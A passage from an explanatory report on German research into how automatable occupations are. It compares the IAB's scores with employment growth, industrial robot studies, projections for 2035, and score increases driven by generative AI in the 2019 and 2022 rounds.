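This is compatible with the negative association in their journal article, because growth can be slower on average in high-scoring occupations even if the score is nearly useless for predicting what will happen to any one of them.

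Kropp and colleagues extended the comparison to June 2017 in their 2018 report. They grouped 1,089 occupations by score and counted employees subject to social insurance:

| Employment growth in Germany, 2013 to 2017 | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | +2.3% | +7.4% | +13.1% |
| Helper | +14.8% | +21.8% | +28.9% |
| Skilled worker | +0.7% | +4.8% | +8.8% |
| Specialist | +2.6% | +7.4% | +11.4% |
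| Expert | −14.2% | +9.6% | +15.3% |

At every requirement level, employment grew more slowly where scores were higher. It fell only among high-scoring experts, a group of just four occupations. Overall employment grew by 9.3 percent. If the high group, roughly 4.4 million people in 2013, had grown at that rate, it would have had about 300,000 more people in 2017 than it did. That gap is noticeable but far smaller than a quarter of all jobs, and automation may not have caused all of it.

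The score also mattered less than the type of job. High-scoring helper occupations grew faster than low-scoring occupations as a whole, even though helpers' tasks were the ones machines could most often do. In Saxony-Anhalt, employment in high-scoring helper occupations rose by 30.4 percent, compared with 19.8 percent in low-scoring ones. The number of helpers in paper and packaging tripled there despite a high score, while the number of skilled textile workers halved. Kropp and colleagues conclude that factors other than the score mainly determine how an occupation develops.

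Warehouse work is a useful case because it contributed so much to the jump from 15 to 25 percent. *Berufe und berufliche Aus- und Weiterbildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt* (Leber and Matthes 2018) used it as the example of what machines could do by 2016. If high scores led quickly to job losses, warehouses should be among the first places where those losses appear.

Kropp and colleagues found in their 2026 report that the number of warehouse helpers in Saxony-Anhalt rose by 5,700, or over a quarter, to about 25,900 between 2013 and 2024, even though the occupation had already scored 66 percent in the 2013 round. The number of skilled warehouse workers also rose, by almost 2,500, so employers were not simply replacing skilled staff with helpers. Online shopping had created more work for warehouses, presumably more than was lost to machines.

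Across all occupations in the state, those with higher scores in the 2013 round tended to have slightly better employment growth up to 2024, but the association was negligible. For Germany as a whole, it was negative and also weak. This is better evidence than the comparison up to 2016, because eleven years is long enough for employers to have bought many of the machines that the coders had in mind in 2013. But it covers only the change in the number of people in each occupation, not how much of the work machines had taken over.

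### Why automation can leave employment steady

A high score does not necessarily mean that jobs will disappear, partly because firms tend to invest when business is good. Matthes and colleagues point out that a firm expecting lower sales is unlikely to buy robots, while one expecting good earnings may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Machines can also make a product cheaper, so that customers buy more of it. Whether this saves jobs in the same occupation depends on how much more they buy. If they buy hardly any more, the firm needs fewer people, although new jobs may appear elsewhere when customers spend what they save.

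Research on industrial robots better shows what happens after firms install machines. Matthes and colleagues summarise a study by Wolfgang Dauth and others, which compared German regions between 1994 and 2014. Over this period, the number of robots rose from fewer than two to 7.6 per 1,000 workers. Each additional robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, and robots accounted for about 23 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment. But services added about two jobs for each robot, and total employment did not fall.

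People already working in manufacturing were, if anything, more likely to stay with their employer when robots arrived. Many moved to different and often better jobs with the same employer. Manufacturing employment shrank mainly because fewer young people started their careers in it. Wages fell for fitters, machine setters and metal formers, whose work the robots affected directly, and rose for engineers, technicians and managers.

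So automation can hurt people without causing mass dismissals. A young person who never gets a factory job is not counted as a job loss, and neither is a fitter who keeps the job at lower pay. Employment figures for high-scoring occupations would not reflect the fitter's lower pay. But the study covers only industrial robots, which are a small part of the technology behind the IAB's scores, so it provides little evidence about software that processes tax returns or loan applications.

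The IAB and the research institute ZEW surveyed establishments about digital technology more broadly. Kropp and colleagues report that investment in this technology had led to neither massive job losses nor clear gains. The losses that did occur mostly affected helpers in services that require little specialist knowledge. A third of establishments had not yet looked into using digital technology, so the results reflect an early stage of adoption.

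The IAB also modelled what might happen by 2035, comparing a fully digitised economy with one in which technology keeps advancing as before. Full digitisation would eliminate about 1.5 million jobs and create nearly as many, according to Kropp and colleagues. Baden-Württemberg, the state with the greatest upheaval relative to its number of jobs, would lose about 210,000 jobs and gain about 200,000, according to a press release carried by the news service idw. Together these amount to almost 7 percent of all jobs in the state.

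The 1.5 million cannot be compared directly with the 7.9 million employees in high-scoring occupations in the 2016 round, because it counts only jobs that would disappear in one scenario but not in the other. Technology also advances in the comparison scenario, and the figure leaves out jobs that disappear in both. The projection is also a model of the future, so it cannot confirm that job losses will be small. It shows that IAB researchers expected large shifts between occupations and almost no change in the total number of jobs.

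### The 2019 and 2022 rounds

The share of employees in high-scoring occupations kept rising after 2016. *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* (Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus, 2024) reports that it reached 34 percent in the 2019 round and 38 percent, or 13 million people, in the 2022 round. The increase slowed from 10 percentage points between the first two rounds to 9 and then 4. The share in low-scoring occupations fell from 28 percent in the 2016 round to 21 percent in the 2022 round.

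The kind of work affected changed more than the headline figure suggests:

| Average score | 2016 round | 2019 round | 2022 round | Latest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 58% | 59% | 57% | −1.8 |
| Skilled worker | 54% | 58% | 62% | +3.5 |
| Specialist | 40% | 45% | 50% | +5.1 |
| Expert | 24% | 26% | 36% | +9.7 |

The helpers' score would have stayed about the same, rather than falling slightly, if Germany had not revised how it classifies occupations. In the 2016 round, scores had risen most for helpers and least for experts. By the 2022 round the pattern had reversed, so the conclusion that new technology mostly replaces simple tasks was right for 2013 to 2016 but no longer held by 2022.

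The headline figure barely reflects this change, because most expert occupations still score far below the 70 percent threshold. But that does not fully explain the slowdown. Growth in the average score across all occupations, which does not depend on the threshold, also slowed in Saxony-Anhalt. According to Kropp and colleagues, the average rose by 8.7 points in the 2016 round, 3.4 in 2019 and 2.6 in 2022.

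The biggest reversal was in IT and natural science, where job profiles had seemed to keep pace with technology in the 2016 round. Between the 2019 and 2022 rounds, the average score there rose more than in any other segment, to 52.5 percent. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, had made programming automatable. Scores for software developers rose by about 30 points. The change also affected scientists and other highly qualified people who write scripts at work.

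Grienberger and colleagues report that scores in other fields rose from 20 to 40 percent for journalists and writers, and from 50 to 88 percent for fashion designers. Machines could now do every core task of dubbing actors. But about half of all occupations had the same score as in 2019, and some scores fell. The score for cemetery workers fell from 60 to 44 percent because their core tasks now included trimming hedges and clearing snow.

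It is unclear how these newer scores relate to employment. Grienberger and colleagues write that employment has so far grown less in occupations with higher scores, but leave open whether this will continue. The pattern may change because employment grew quickly between 2013 and 2017 in low-scoring expert occupations, the kinds of jobs in which scores have since risen most. The link between high scores and weaker growth could disappear if employers keep hiring experts anyway, or become stronger if AI starts to replace them.

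Early data suggest that AI has had little effect on the total number of jobs. *Artificial intelligence technologies, skills demand and employment* (2024), an IAB discussion paper, measures how far an establishment has adopted AI by the share of its job advertisements that mention AI skills. Establishments with a higher share showed no difference in overall employment growth, but slightly more growth in jobs for highly skilled workers. Few establishments advertised for such skills at the time, so this is weak evidence of the effects of widespread use.

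Kropp and colleagues cite an IW survey in which only a third of firms had introduced AI by 2024, and nearly two thirds found its benefits hard to judge. They also report a warning from the job site Indeed that generative AI can do the simple tasks firms usually give to beginners, which would make it harder to start a career. This would resemble the effect of industrial robots, which affected new entrants more than existing staff. In a newer projection, the IAB again expects AI to eliminate and create roughly equal numbers of jobs, while raising economic growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year over 15 years.

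AI has also improved greatly since 2022. Grienberger and colleagues described code-writing AI as still rather error-prone and dependent on well-written instructions. As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The coders would probably now rate more of the work of programmers and other experts as automatable. However, Kropp and colleagues still used the 2022 round in their 2026 report. If the IAB keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish a round for 2025 technology in about 2027.
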